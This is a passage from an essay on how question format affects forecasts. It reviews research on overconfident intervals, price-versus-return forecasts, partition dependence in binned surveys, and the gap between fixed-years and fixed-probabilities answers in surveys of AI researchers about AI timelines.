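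None of these figures shows whether a person's two distributions for the same question match. The reported results cover accuracy and errors, not the distance between the two distributions. Two very different distributions can earn similar scores, and a person can forecast reliably in both formats while giving a different median in each. The experiment collected the answers needed for a direct comparison, but three other surveys came between the first answer and the second, and people may have changed their minds in the meantime on a subject like the rouble.

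### Producing an interval and judging one

Research on overconfidence provides more evidence. In interval production, a person names the two ends of an interval with a given probability, such as 90%. In interval evaluation, the person sees an interval and judges the probability that it contains the true value. The first task is a fixed-probability question and the second is a fixed-value question, each about both ends of a distribution at once.

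Intervals that people produce are usually much too narrow. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (2024), participants set limits that were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time, but on average the limits contained it between 30% and 35% of the time. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, note that even intervals given with 100% confidence often contain only about 40% of the true values. Direct probability judgements tend to be much more realistic. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson called this contrast format dependence in a 1999 paper. However, Hansson and colleagues point out that the 1999 paper compared intervals with judgements about one tail, such as the probability that Burma has more than 75 million people, so the event changed along with the format.

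To remove this difference, Hansson and colleagues had people judge intervals that others had produced. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Another twenty students each received one producer's intervals in random order and judged the probability that each interval contained the true population. The judges' probabilities were about ten percentage points higher than the share of intervals that did. The producers were significantly more overconfident than the judges (p = 0.004). When the judges then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the producers.

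Since both groups' scores use the same intervals, the share of correct intervals cancels out of the comparison. The difference in overconfidence is therefore the difference between the average probabilities the two groups gave those intervals. The producers' average was 75% by design, and the judges' was lower.

This could happen even if every student were consistent, although it looks like a direct violation of consistency. People centre intervals on their own best guess, and someone with a different best guess should find the same interval less probable. Suppose two forecasters have lognormal beliefs about a wait, with medians of 10 and 27 years and the standard deviation of 1 for ln T used earlier. The first forecaster's central 75% interval runs from 3.2 to 32 years, but the second gives that interval a probability of only 55%. The second forecaster would also give 75% to an interval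 of their own, so the judges' later return to overconfidence doesn't show that they were inconsistent either.

In two more experiments, reported in *Subjective probability intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that overconfidence almost disappeared when participants judged the probability that the same intervals contained the quantity. This strengthens the case that the format affects measured overconfidence. But it has the same weakness as evidence about consistency wherever the person judging an interval did not produce it. The cleanest test would have people judge their own intervals, long enough afterwards to have forgotten them and with other intervals mixed in.

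If the inconsistency occurs within individuals, it matters most for the tails. Suppose a forecaster gives 2.8 to 36 years as a central 80% interval for a wait, but later gives the same interval only a 60% probability, with the rest split evenly between the two sides. Lognormal distributions fitted to the two answers both have a median of ten years, but the first gives about a 5% chance of arrival within two years and the second about 15%. In surveys of AI researchers, the two formats also produce different median dates, which a difference in width alone can't explain.

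### The sampling explanation

Hansson and colleagues suggest that people answer both kinds of question by recalling a few similar cases and treating this small sample as if it were the complete set. Someone who doesn't know Burma's population might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. To produce an interval, they take its ends from the sample, so a 100% interval runs from the smallest of the four populations to the largest. To judge an interval, they report the share of the recalled countries that fall inside it. In this "naïve sampling model", people use what they remember without distortion, but they don't allow for how small the sample is.

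A short calculation shows why this makes produced intervals too narrow. Suppose the unknown value and the n remembered values are all random draws from the same class, with no ties. Then the unknown value is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 places when they are put in order. It lies outside the remembered range only if it is the smallest or the largest, so

P(inside the range) = 1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1).

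An interval that feels certain contains the truth 50% of the time with three remembered cases, 60% with four and 75% with seven. Hansson and colleagues got the same 50% for three cases when they simulated the process with the populations of 188 countries. The formula uses only the order of the values, so it gives the same answer for waits, log waits or rates.

Intervals with less than 100% confidence have the same problem. Hansson and colleagues calculate that, for samples of four from a normal distribution, the middle 50% of the sample covers only 39% of the population even if the sample is centred correctly, because small samples understate the spread. Usually the sample is also off-centre, which reduces coverage to 34%. People who assume the sample matches the population don't correct for either error.

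When people judge the probability of a given interval, the same small sample causes much less bias. Suppose an interval contains 60% of the class. One person may find two of their four remembered cases inside it and another may find three, but the average share across many people will be 60%. Each judgement can still be far off, and with four cases a person can answer only 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Hansson and colleagues open with a customer asking a banker about next year's interest rate, and conclude that the customer should name an interval and ask for its probability. On their model, this removes most of the bias from the answer but leaves a lot of noise.

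The format effect depends on the judge recalling a different sample of cases from the producer's. If both recall the same cases, all of them fall inside the producer's 100% interval, so the judge also says 100%. Hansson and colleagues suggest that partly overlapping samples explain why their judges were overconfident by about ten points, although the model predicted almost no overconfidence. For the same reason, a person who judges their own interval a minute after producing it should show little inconsistency, and more after a long delay.

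### How the explanation compares with its rivals

The sampling model has also passed some tests that didn't involve intervals. In four experiments on single best guesses, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found that people sometimes guess a value that they know, when asked, to be the least probable. This is easier to explain if people average a few remembered values than if they consult the full distribution, because the average of values from two separate clusters can fall in the gap between them. A model in which people draw small samples, limited by short-term memory, fitted the data from all four experiments better than one in which they had stored the whole distribution.

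Hansson's 2007 thesis, *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, presents evidence that short-term memory limits how many cases a person uses at once, so experience alone doesn't remove the overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues had expected experts to do better because they have more cases to draw on. The thesis also reports that overconfidence rises with age for produced intervals but not for probability judgements. This would be expected if older people hold fewer cases in mind, since a smaller sample narrows the intervals but leaves the average share unbiased.

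Dorst and Mandelkern offer an explanation that doesn't involve memory. A guess has to be informative as well as accurate. The population of the United Kingdom is between one million and one billion, but that range isn't very informative. People may therefore choose narrower intervals than their beliefs support. This also explains format dependence, since a person who judges a given interval doesn't choose its width. On this account, the interval a person produces doesn't faithfully report their distribution, and both answers may come from the same belief. Payment for accuracy should then widen the intervals, and some experiments that combined payment with questions about frequencies did reduce overconfidence. But a wish to be informative doesn't by itself predict the effects of memory and age, so both mechanisms could be at work.

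Another possible explanation is that people who produce intervals neglect outcomes far from their best guess. If so, asking them about every possible outcome should correct this. But Hu and Simmons (2019) found that asking people for a full distribution usually made them more overconfident, so this neglect is unlikely to be the main reason that judged intervals look better.

Narrowness may not be the only problem with people's ranges. In the experiment on Fermian guesstimation, most of the true values outside the participants' ranges fell below them, because the participants had set both limits too high. If people sampled fairly from the right class, the truth should fall below the range about as often as above it. The hit rates of 30% to 35% are also lower than the model predicts for samples of three or more cases, so the model would need samples of about two to match them. A biased choice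 of comparison cases could explain both results, but it would contradict the model's assumption that people's memories are undistorted.

Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), in *Wide of the mark*, avoided the problem of missing knowledge by asking about chance events with known probability distributions. People's distributions were systematically too wide. They should have been too narrow if overconfident intervals came from a general habit of believing in too narrow a range.

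A newer sampling theory can accommodate this. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people also imagine a small number of outcomes, but when they report probabilities they adjust for the small sample by starting from equal probabilities for all the available answers. Suppose this starting point counts as one imagined outcome per answer. Someone who imagines four outcomes, all inside an interval, then reports (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83%, instead of 100%. If there are five ranges and all four outcomes fall in one, the person gives that range 5/9, or 56%, and the others 11% each, a much wider distribution than the sample alone suggests. For intervals that people produce themselves, the theory keeps the older assumption. *The samplr package* (2026), which provides software for simulating the theory, assumes that people draw a fixed number of samples, following Juslin, Winman and Hansson.

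The two theories make different predictions about people who immediately judge the probability of their own intervals. If the remembered cases haven't changed, the naïve model predicts that people will still give a 100% interval a probability of 100%, while the newer theory predicts a lower figure. For very narrow intervals, the newer theory predicts that people will shift small probabilities up towards 50% and so give these intervals too much probability, while the naïve model predicts no such shift.

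In the newer theory, the value named in a question can also influence which outcomes come to mind. After people compare a quantity with a stated value, their estimates tend to move towards that value if it is far from the truth and away from it if it is close. A forecaster who first judges the chance of arrival within fifty years may therefore give a different median from one who first considers ten years. Researchers who ask each person both kinds of question need to vary the stated values as well as the order, or they may mistake the influence of one value for an effect of the format.

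## Do forecasts change when the variable is put on another scale?

An investor who expects a share priced at 100 euros to reach 103 in a month has forecast a return of 3%. The conversion is linear, because it only subtracts today's known price and divides by it, so medians, means and modes all carry over exactly. Prices and returns are therefore a cleaner test than waits and rates, where a consistent person can report a mean wait and a mean rate that don't convert into each other. Both answers are also values, which avoids the difficulty of comparing a value with a probability.

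### Prices and returns

Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016) ran this test three times in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2019. In the first two studies, 179 and 169 people at a laboratory in Mannheim forecast artificial assets from charts of the past year. Each person saw either a line chart of the price or a bar chart of the monthly returns, then forecast either next month's price or next month's return, which made four groups. They had to give a figure that the outcome was equally likely to exceed or fall below, which is the median. Each simulated history went to one person in each group, so no group had better assets than another.

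People who forecast returns were more optimistic than people who forecast prices, by 2.4 percentage points a month in the first study and 1.9 in the second. Return charts lowered forecasts by 1.7 and 1.0 points, although the second effect narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level. In the third study, 212 finance professionals forecast the DAX, a German share index, using their usual information. Those asked for a return were 1.1 points a month more optimistic than those asked for the level of the index. Their question was worded only as "I expect", so some may have given a mean, but that should make no difference under a linear conversion.

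These effects are large. The artificial assets drifted up or down by an average of 1.4% a month, so in both laboratory studies the effect of the question's wording was larger than the average drift. The assets' monthly returns had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If a forecaster's distribution is normal with that standard deviation, moving its median by 2.4 points changes the CDF by up to 0.16, the same as the gap between the forecasts with median waits of ten and fifteen years in the earlier lognormal example. The professionals' shift of 1.1 points changes the CDF by up to about 0.07.

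The two effects in the first study add up to the following differences (in percentage points per month) from the group that saw and forecast prices.

| | Forecast a price | Forecast a return |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a price chart | 0 | +2.4 |
| Saw a return chart | −1.7 | +0.7 |

The two groups that used one format throughout differ by only 0.7 points in the first study and 0.9 in the second. The sums assume that neither effect depends on the other, but Glaser and colleagues also conclude that the groups with mismatched formats account for both results. Much of the inconsistency seems to arise when people convert what they have seen into the units of the answer.

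Paying participants for accuracy did not remove the effect. In the first study, every participant received four euros. In the second, the most accurate fifth received 21 euros and the rest received six. The effect was somewhat smaller in the second study, but that study also had twice as many charts and an extra question, so payment may not explain the difference.

Experience did not remove the effect either. The professionals had worked in finance for 23 years on average, and the effect persisted among those who regularly forecast the index at work in a format close to the one they were assigned. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, but the professionals also forecast a different asset, had more information and answered a different question, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of experience.

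Cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuition, helped more. The standard test for it consists of questions that each have an intuitive but wrong answer. Each additional correct answer out of seven reduced the effect of asking for returns by 0.6 points in the first study and 0.9 in the second. Numeracy scores did not significantly change the effect, so avoiding the error seems to have depended more on stopping to check than on being good at mathematics.

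### Why returns produced higher forecasts

Part of the reason may be that people are reluctant to write negative numbers. Someone who expects a price of 100 to fall to 97 can write 97 when asked for the price, but has to write −3 when asked for the return. People asked for returns were about 18 percentage points less likely to forecast a fall than people asked for prices. Forgotten minus signs don't explain this. In the second study, participants first said whether they expected a rise, a fall or neither, and the effect remained after Glaser and colleagues removed the forecasts that contradicted those answers. They calculate that if people replaced 30% of their negative returns with a small positive number such as 1, 2 or 3, forecasts would rise by 0.6 points.

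People may also average past returns incorrectly. If a price rises from 100 to 150 in a year, dividing the 50% gain by twelve gives 4.2% a month, but the steady monthly return that produces this gain is 3.4%. If the price falls from 100 to 50, the same shortcut gives −4.2% instead of −5.6%. The shortcut is too optimistic in both cases, but it would have added only 0.1 points in the experiment, because most of the price changes there were much smaller. The two mistakes together account for well under half of the effect.

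There was less evidence for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the person has just seen. Someone looking at prices around 100 might forecast too high a return because the numbers on the screen are large. To test this, Glaser and colleagues started half of the second study's price histories at 1,000. Anchoring should have made the effect larger for these histories, but they found no significant increase.

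The format also changed which evidence people used. Those who saw and forecast prices extrapolated from only the latest three months, while those who saw and forecast returns considered the whole year. An error in the final conversion would not produce this difference, so some participants had apparently formed different expectations from the same data.

The scale affects the width of forecasts as well as their centre. In *Scale Dependence of Overconfidence in Stock Market Volatility Forecasts* (Glaser, Langer and colleagues, 2008), about 250 students at two German universities gave medians and confidence intervals for seven stock market series. Half the students answered in prices and half in returns. Both groups underestimated how much returns vary, and the returns group underestimated it more. The ends of an interval are quantiles, so they should have converted exactly between prices and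 returns.

The naïve sampling model does not by itself explain this difference between the groups, because it predicts that intervals will contain the truth equally often on either scale. It would need a further assumption, such as that people recall fewer cases, or more similar ones, when they think about returns.

It is less clear that asking for returns always makes forecasts more optimistic. According to Glaser and colleagues, a 2007 study by an overlapping team found that asking for returns led to higher forecasts only when the past trend was upwards, which suggests that people extrapolate trends more strongly when they think in returns. The later studies found no significant dependence on the trend, possibly because they used simulated assets, whereas the 2007 study used real ones and showed participants the names of some of them.

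A later market experiment gives some support to the extrapolation account. Its 504 participants forecast in groups of six, and each group's average forecast largely determined the next price, so optimistic forecasts could raise prices and encourage more optimism. Prices stayed within 10% of the asset's underlying value for at least 40 consecutive periods in 14 of the 45 markets where people forecast prices, but in only 4 of the 39 where they forecast returns. Participants who forecast returns also extrapolated past price changes more strongly. A few forecasts were extreme, some probably because of typing errors, and these were more common in the price markets. With all markets included, some statistical tests found no significant difference between the price and return markets, but the return markets were clearly less stable when markets with extreme forecasts were excluded. Unlike in the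 individual studies, it made no difference whether people saw past prices or past returns.

### Dates and durations

"On what date will it arrive?" and "In how many days will it arrive?" differ only by a fixed starting point, so the answers should again match, whatever summary people report. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2009), in *Anchoring on the "Here" and "Now" in Time and Distance Judgments*, found instead that when the length of an interval was uncertain, people who answered in days gave consistently shorter estimates than people who named a date.

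LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that people who count units start from the present and move forward one unit at a time, but stop too soon. This would also explain why people gave longer estimates when they counted in larger units, since each step would take them further, and why a warning about stopping too soon reduced the gap.

The difference may also come from perception, if a date seems closer than the same period given in days. In *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, Bröder and Krauß (2026) showed people a date and a number of days and gave them six seconds to compare the two periods. In the first study, with 140 participants, a date about 117 days away seemed as distant as "100 days". In the second, with 80 participants, the figure was about 107 days. The second estimate is more reliable because the first study used too narrow a range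 of differences and always asked for the shorter period, so a habit of picking the date could have affected the result.

This was not a forecasting task, since both periods were given, but it suggests how a forecast could shift. A person with only a vague sense of how far off an event is might look for an answer that feels equally distant. If dates feel closer than the same period in days, that person would choose a later date, which is the direction LeBoeuf and Shafir found. However, perception doesn't obviously explain why a warning helped, and both of Bröder and Krauß's studies used periods of less than a year. Neither explanation gives a reliable correction for forecasts of events decades away.

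### Time per task and work per hour

A manager can ask how long a job will take or how much of it a team can finish in a week. As with dates and levels, the medians should match. If a person's median forecast is that they will finish twelve pages in an hour, their median forecast of the time needed for twelve pages should be an hour.

Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen (2011), in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes*, found that inverting the question reverses a familiar bias in time estimates. People tend to overestimate how long small tasks take and underestimate how long large ones take, which implies that they work faster on large tasks. When asked instead how much work they would do in a given time, people gave estimates that implied they work faster in short periods.

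*Productivity forecasts depend on whether you focus on work completed* (Fradera, 2011) describes one of the experiments, in which students imagined having read part of a book. Some estimated how long it had taken to read either two or 32 pages, and others estimated how much they had read in either three or 48 minutes. The estimates implied a faster reading speed, in pages per minute, for 32 pages than for two, but a slower speed for 48 minutes than for three.

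Both patterns appear if people's answers change too little when the amount in the question changes. Suppose a person's estimate of the time for n pages is

t = c · nᵇ, with b less than 1.

If b is ½, four times as many pages take only twice as long, so the person seems to speed up. Solving for n gives

n = (t/c)^(1/b),

so to be consistent the person would have to say that twice the time is enough for four times as many pages. If they apply the same compression to the second question, they will instead say that four times as long is enough for only twice as many pages. Both answers come from one habit, but no single relation between time and pages fits both.

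The workplace evidence is weaker. Fradera reports that 94 IT professionals estimated an imaginary developer's work on a real software project. They expected the developer to do more work per hour in a 20-hour period than in a 100-hour one. When they instead estimated the hours needed for a small or large part of the project, the implied speed did not vary with the size of the part, so the reversal appeared in only one of the two formats.

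An earlier pair of experiments found large differences in the final estimate. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, asked 54 people at a web-development company about a small software system. One group estimated the hours needed for the whole system. The other group first said how many of the system's features the company could deliver in a week of about 30 working hours, then estimated the hours needed for the rest. The median total was 220 hours in the first group and 85 in the second. In an earlier study, 46 companies priced almost the same system and their median was 190 hours, which suggests the second group was too optimistic.

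The second experiment changed the final question so that both groups estimated the total hours. The medians were 200 hours for those who went straight to this question and 120 for those who first considered a week's work. With only 54 people in the comparison, the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the first question must have influenced the second, because both groups gave their final answer in hours and converting units can't explain it. The first question's wording may also have contributed, since it asked what would be "possible" in a week, while the question about total hours in the first experiment asked what was "most likely".

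The length of the period also affected the estimates. In another experiment by Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik, students estimated how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages by hand. Those who first estimated how many pages the friend would copy in half an hour gave a median of four pages and a median total time of 270 minutes. Those who were first asked about two hours gave medians of eight pages and 420 minutes, so the page estimate only doubled when the time quadrupled. A forecaster who is asked about progress in the next month may therefore reach an earlier completion date than one who is asked about the next year.

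### Errors of arithmetic

Some well-known scale effects involve no uncertainty about the future. A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year saves about 120 gallons of fuel by replacing a car that does 12 miles per gallon with one that does 14, but only 107 by going from 28 to 40. Fuel use is proportional to the reciprocal of miles per gallon, so the same increase in miles per gallon saves more fuel in a less efficient car. When 77 students ranked five replacements by how much fuel they would save, 60% ranked them by the increase in miles per gallon and 1% ranked them correctly. In another experiment, people chose which half of a town's fleet to upgrade. When they were also given the figures in gallons per 100 miles, the share who chose the larger saving rose from 25% to 64%. The participants had all the information they needed, so their errors are not evidence for or against the consistency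 of their beliefs.

Forecasts also changed in an experiment on growth rates and doubling times, two ways to describe exponential growth that also appear in models of AI progress. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked 459 students at Swiss universities to estimate how many cases an outbreak that began with 974 would reach after 30 days. Some read that cases grew by 26% a day and others that they doubled every three days, which is almost the same speed. The correct answer was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 among students who saw the growth rate and 256,000 among those who saw the doubling time. A person can count through the ten doublings in 30 days, but a 26% daily rise has to be compounded 30 times.

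Two other groups estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. The median answer in both was 30 days, which is correct. Because cases only rise, the group test described earlier applies. Among people shown growth rates, 58% said a million cases would take at most 30 days, but only 10% of those asked for the number of cases gave a figure at least as high as the correct one. With doubling times, the shares were 79% and 33%. These gaps of 48 and 46 points are hard to dismiss, although answers of exactly 30 days may inflate them and the mention of a million cases may have served as a hint.

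Linear thinking explains part of this. If the outbreak added 26% of the original 974 cases each day, it would reach about 8,600 cases after 30 days, much closer to the median answer of 15,000 than to a million. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) discusses a model in which a person's answer is a weighted average of linear and exponential growth. Matching the median of 15,000 requires a weight of only 0.6% on exponential growth. When the same students considered growth of 9% a day, which leads to about 13,000 cases, their median answer was 5,000. Matching that requires a weight of 15%. No single weight fits both medians, so the model describes the direction of the error better than its size.

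Such errors matter when a forecaster derives one estimate from another. Someone may have a reasonable belief about a growth rate and still misjudge the date when the quantity will reach a given level. Doing the calculation with a calculator would correct the date without changing the belief about growth.

### Bins of equal width

Many surveys list ranges of values, or bins, and ask for the probability of each. The designer can space the bins equally in years, such as 0 to 20 and 20 to 40, or equally in log years, such as 5 to 10 and 10 to 20. The choice would not matter for people with a fixed distribution in mind, because they could add up the probability in any bin.

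It does matter in practice, because people's answers are biased towards equal probabilities for all the bins. This is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that a typical person starts by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjusts too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes a judged probability as a mixture of this equal share and the person's actual support for the event. With n bins, this can be written as

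qᵢ = λ/n + (1 − λ)pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of bin i under the person's belief, qᵢ is the answer, and λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares.

In this example, the earlier lognormal forecaster has a median wait of ten years and λ is 0.3. One survey uses the bins 0–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80 and over 80 years. Another uses bins that double in width: under 5, 5–10, 10–20, 20–40 and over 40 years. Both surveys have boundaries at 20 and 40 years, so their answers can be compared there without fitting a curve.

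| Probability of arrival | Belief | Answer with 20-year bins | Answer with doubling bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 76% | 59% | 71% |
| Within 40 years | 92% | 76% | 88% |

The belief implies an 8% chance of a wait longer than 40 years. In the answers, this chance is 12% with doubling bins and 24% with 20-year bins. It is higher with 20-year bins because three of the five lie beyond 40 years and each receives some probability.

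An analyst can estimate the pull without knowing what anyone believes. If k of the n bins lie below a boundary, adding up the formula gives an answer of λk/n + (1 − λ)F for the probability below it, where F is the person's actual CDF there. Randomly assigned groups should have the same average F, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one group's average answer from the other's. What remains is

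λ(k₁/n₁ − k₂/n₂).

In the example, three of the five doubling bins are below 20 years, compared with one of the five wide bins. The probabilities given to that range therefore differ by 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percentage points, as in the table. An analyst can calculate λ from an observed gap and then remove the equal share from each answer. This correction assumes that λ is the same for both sets of bins.

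That assumption may be wrong. In the newer sampling theory discussed in the previous section, people start with one imagined outcome per possible answer and then imagine N more. This leads to the same formula with λ = n/(N + n), where n is the number of bins. If N is four, λ is 0.33 for two bins and 0.71 for ten. Under this theory, using more bins makes the bias stronger, whereas a fixed λ implies that it stays the same. Comparing surveys with different numbers of bins would distinguish between the two accounts.

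The pull probably also varies between people. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found a similar tendency when people divided money among beneficiaries or spread consumption over time. It was weaker among people with more relevant experience or stronger preferences. A specialist with a firm view may therefore need a smaller correction than someone who has never considered the question.

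In *Measuring inflation expectations*, Becker, Dürsch and Eife (2026) ran two large survey experiments, one in the United States and one in Germany, in which they asked the same question about inflation with different sets of bins. Shifting the bins shifted the forecasts in the same direction, and narrowing or widening the bins made the forecasts narrower or wider. They report that the mean forecast, the uncertainty and the disagreement between people could each change by several percentage points. Many central banks aim for 2% inflation, so a change of that size can determine whether the public appears to trust the target.

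Some of this movement may be reasonable, if respondents who know little about inflation take the bins as a hint. Telling respondents that a computer chose the bins at random would remove this reason to follow the bins. If their answers still moved with the bins, the remaining effect would be bias.

Unlike the effects of prices and returns, partition dependence should not change the answers if the analyst converts each boundary exactly, so that "over 20 years" becomes "a rate below 0.05 a year". The number of bins on each side of every boundary stays the same, so the formula predicts the same answers on both scales. The answers change only if the analyst draws new bins of equal width on the new scale, as survey designers often do.

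### Which explanation fits which result

Anchoring accounts well for the gap between dates and durations, and for the lower estimates after a question about a short period of work. But the compressed sense of quantity described above would also make estimates optimistic after such a question, and anchoring failed its direct test with prices and returns. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik note that psychologists disagree about how anchoring works. People may adjust too little from a starting number, or the number may remind them of cases that agree with it, such as projects that went smoothly.

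Linear thinking can explain the results on fuel use and exponential growth, and the mistaken averaging of past returns. It predicts no gap between forecasts of dates and durations, or between forecasts of next month's price and return, because those conversions are linear. Equal division applies only when people are shown bins, so it can't explain the experiments that asked for a single number.

A broader possibility is that people often have no distribution in mind until someone asks for one. They may construct an answer from whatever evidence the question brings to mind, which would differ between returns and prices. This fits the finding that participants extrapolated from different parts of the same price history. It would also explain how a first question about a week's work could change the answer to an identical second question. However, this explanation fits almost any scale effect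 and rarely predicts its direction. The narrower explanations predict directions, but each covers only some of the cases.

Seeing the conversion should make people consistent if they have a stable belief and convert it badly, but it may not if they construct a new answer for each scale. An experimenter could test this by showing the matching price beside each return as the person types it, and the matching return beside each price. If the gap disappeared, most of it would have come from conversion, although some people might be reconsidering their belief when they saw it in another form. Conversion may not be the whole problem, because the professionals worked in their usual surroundings and could use a calculator, yet those asked for returns were still 1.1 points a month more optimistic.

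## Why do AI researchers give later dates when asked for probabilities by year?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence, has run four surveys since 2016 that ask AI researchers when machines will outperform people at work. The 2023 survey randomly assigned researchers to one of two question formats about the same event. Those who gave probabilities for set years reached a 50% chance 34 years out, while those who gave years for set probabilities reached it 17 years out. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year fall in the survey's combined forecast between 2022 and 2023.

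### The survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 edition of a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 answered. Respondents answered every question about timing with three pairs of a year and a probability. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years format, they gave the probability of the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years. One question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier edition, which the researchers kept so that the editions would stay comparable.

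Each person answered in the same format throughout, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* says was meant to reduce confusion. Nobody answered the same question in both formats, so the survey can be used to compare groups but not one person's two answers.

The figures of 34 and 17 years come from a question about when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Other respondents forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The 2025 journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the combined results of the survey's first three editions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the fourth, and AI Impacts'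 *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the sample sizes.

| Edition | Respondents | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

These forecasts reflect what researchers thought when they answered. The newest answers are from December 2024, although AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026. The fixed-years format had already given later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023, before any of the recent shifts in opinion.

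### What the raw answers show

The figures of 34 and 17 years depend on curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's three pairs of year and probability and then averaged. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers before any fitting.

| Milestone | Median wait for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median probability by year |
|---|---|---|
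| All tasks | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For all tasks, one group gave a 50% probability at twenty years and the other at forty, so the twofold difference does not come from the fitting.

The group test described earlier applies here. At least half of the fixed-probabilities group gave a median of twenty years or less, so at least half of the fixed-years group should have given twenty years a 50% chance or more. But that group's median probability was 30% and its 85th percentile was 75%, so the share who gave 50% or more was between 15% and 50%. Linear interpolation between those two percentiles gives a share of about a third, which would make the gap at least 16 percentage points. About 1,700 people answered the question, so the standard error of the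 difference is 2.4 points. Even if many people answered exactly 50% and the true share was 40%, the gap would be about four standard errors.

The other years are less clear. If the two groups hold the same beliefs, median waits of 5, 20 and 50 years require a median probability between 10% and 50% at ten years, and between 50% and 90% at both twenty and forty. The fixed-years medians were 10%, 30% and 50%, so only the 30% at twenty years falls outside the permitted range, though the other two are at the bottom of theirs. For all occupations, median waits of 40, 70 and 100 years permit 0% to 10% at ten and twenty years, and 10% to 50% at fifty, so the answers of 0%, 2% and 10% all fit. A curve drawn through the fixed-probabilities medians would probably pass well above 10% at fifty years, but that conflict would depend on the choice of curve.

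The strongest evidence comes from a more ordinary milestone, the automation of retail sales. Adamczewski found that "a 50% chance by 2043" was the median answer in the fixed-years group but the 85th percentile in the fixed-probabilities group. So about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave twenty years or less as the wait for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years group, the middle half of the answers for 2043 ranged from 30% to 90%, so at least a quarter of the group gave 30% or less, and at most three quarters gave 50% or more. The share giving at least a 50% chance by 2043 was therefore at least ten points lower in the fixed-years group, and could be as much as 35 points lower. With nearly 390 people in each group, even ten points is more than three standard errors.

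While preparing the 2016 survey, the researchers also put questions about AI to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that these workers, like the experts, consistently gave later dates in the fixed-years format. AI Impacts calls the evidence modest and says it had not seen the bias elsewhere. Still, online workers and AI researchers share little technical knowledge, so the bias probably comes from how people answer such questions rather than from anything particular to AI research.

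### Explanations that the 20-year answers rule out

Asking about three dates divides the future into four periods. Partition dependence would pull answers towards giving each period an equal probability, which means 25%, 50% and 75% by the three dates. At twenty years, the pull is towards 50%, so it can bring a person's answer closer to 50% but can't move it past 50%. If half the group believed the chance was at least 50%, half would still give an answer of at least 50%, however strong the pull. The median answer was 30%, so something else lowered it.

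A difference in width can't explain the later median either. The fixed-years distributions may be wider, since AI Impacts described those in the 2016 data as a little flatter, which fits the experiments on overconfidence. But a wider distribution whose median is still twenty years has 50% of its probability below twenty years.

Respondents may also take the years in the question as a hint about the plausible range. For retail sales, this would make the dates later, because most people in the fixed-probabilities group expected automation well within twenty years and the question covered up to fifty. For all occupations, it should make the dates earlier, because the fixed-probabilities group's median wait was seventy years and the question covered only 10, 20 and 50 years. Yet the fixed-years group gave a median probability of only 10% at fifty years. For all tasks, the middle year in the question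 was the fixed-probabilities group's median, so a pull towards the middle would have changed nothing.

### Explanations that remain

Rounding could contribute to the result for all tasks. Many people seem to choose from a short list of round numbers such as 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 years. Someone who does this and whose real median is 28 years will say 20, and the group test will count them as expecting arrival within 20 years. If their belief is lognormal with the spread used in earlier examples, they would give about a 37% chance for 20 years, not far from the 30% that the other group gave. So the test is least reliable at round numbers of years, which are the ones the survey used. But rounding can't explain the retail result for 2073, fifty years after the survey. Over 85% of the fixed-probabilities group gave a date well before then for a 90% chance of automation, yet the median probability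 in the fixed-years group was only 90%, and this difference doesn't depend on anyone rounding a date across 2073.

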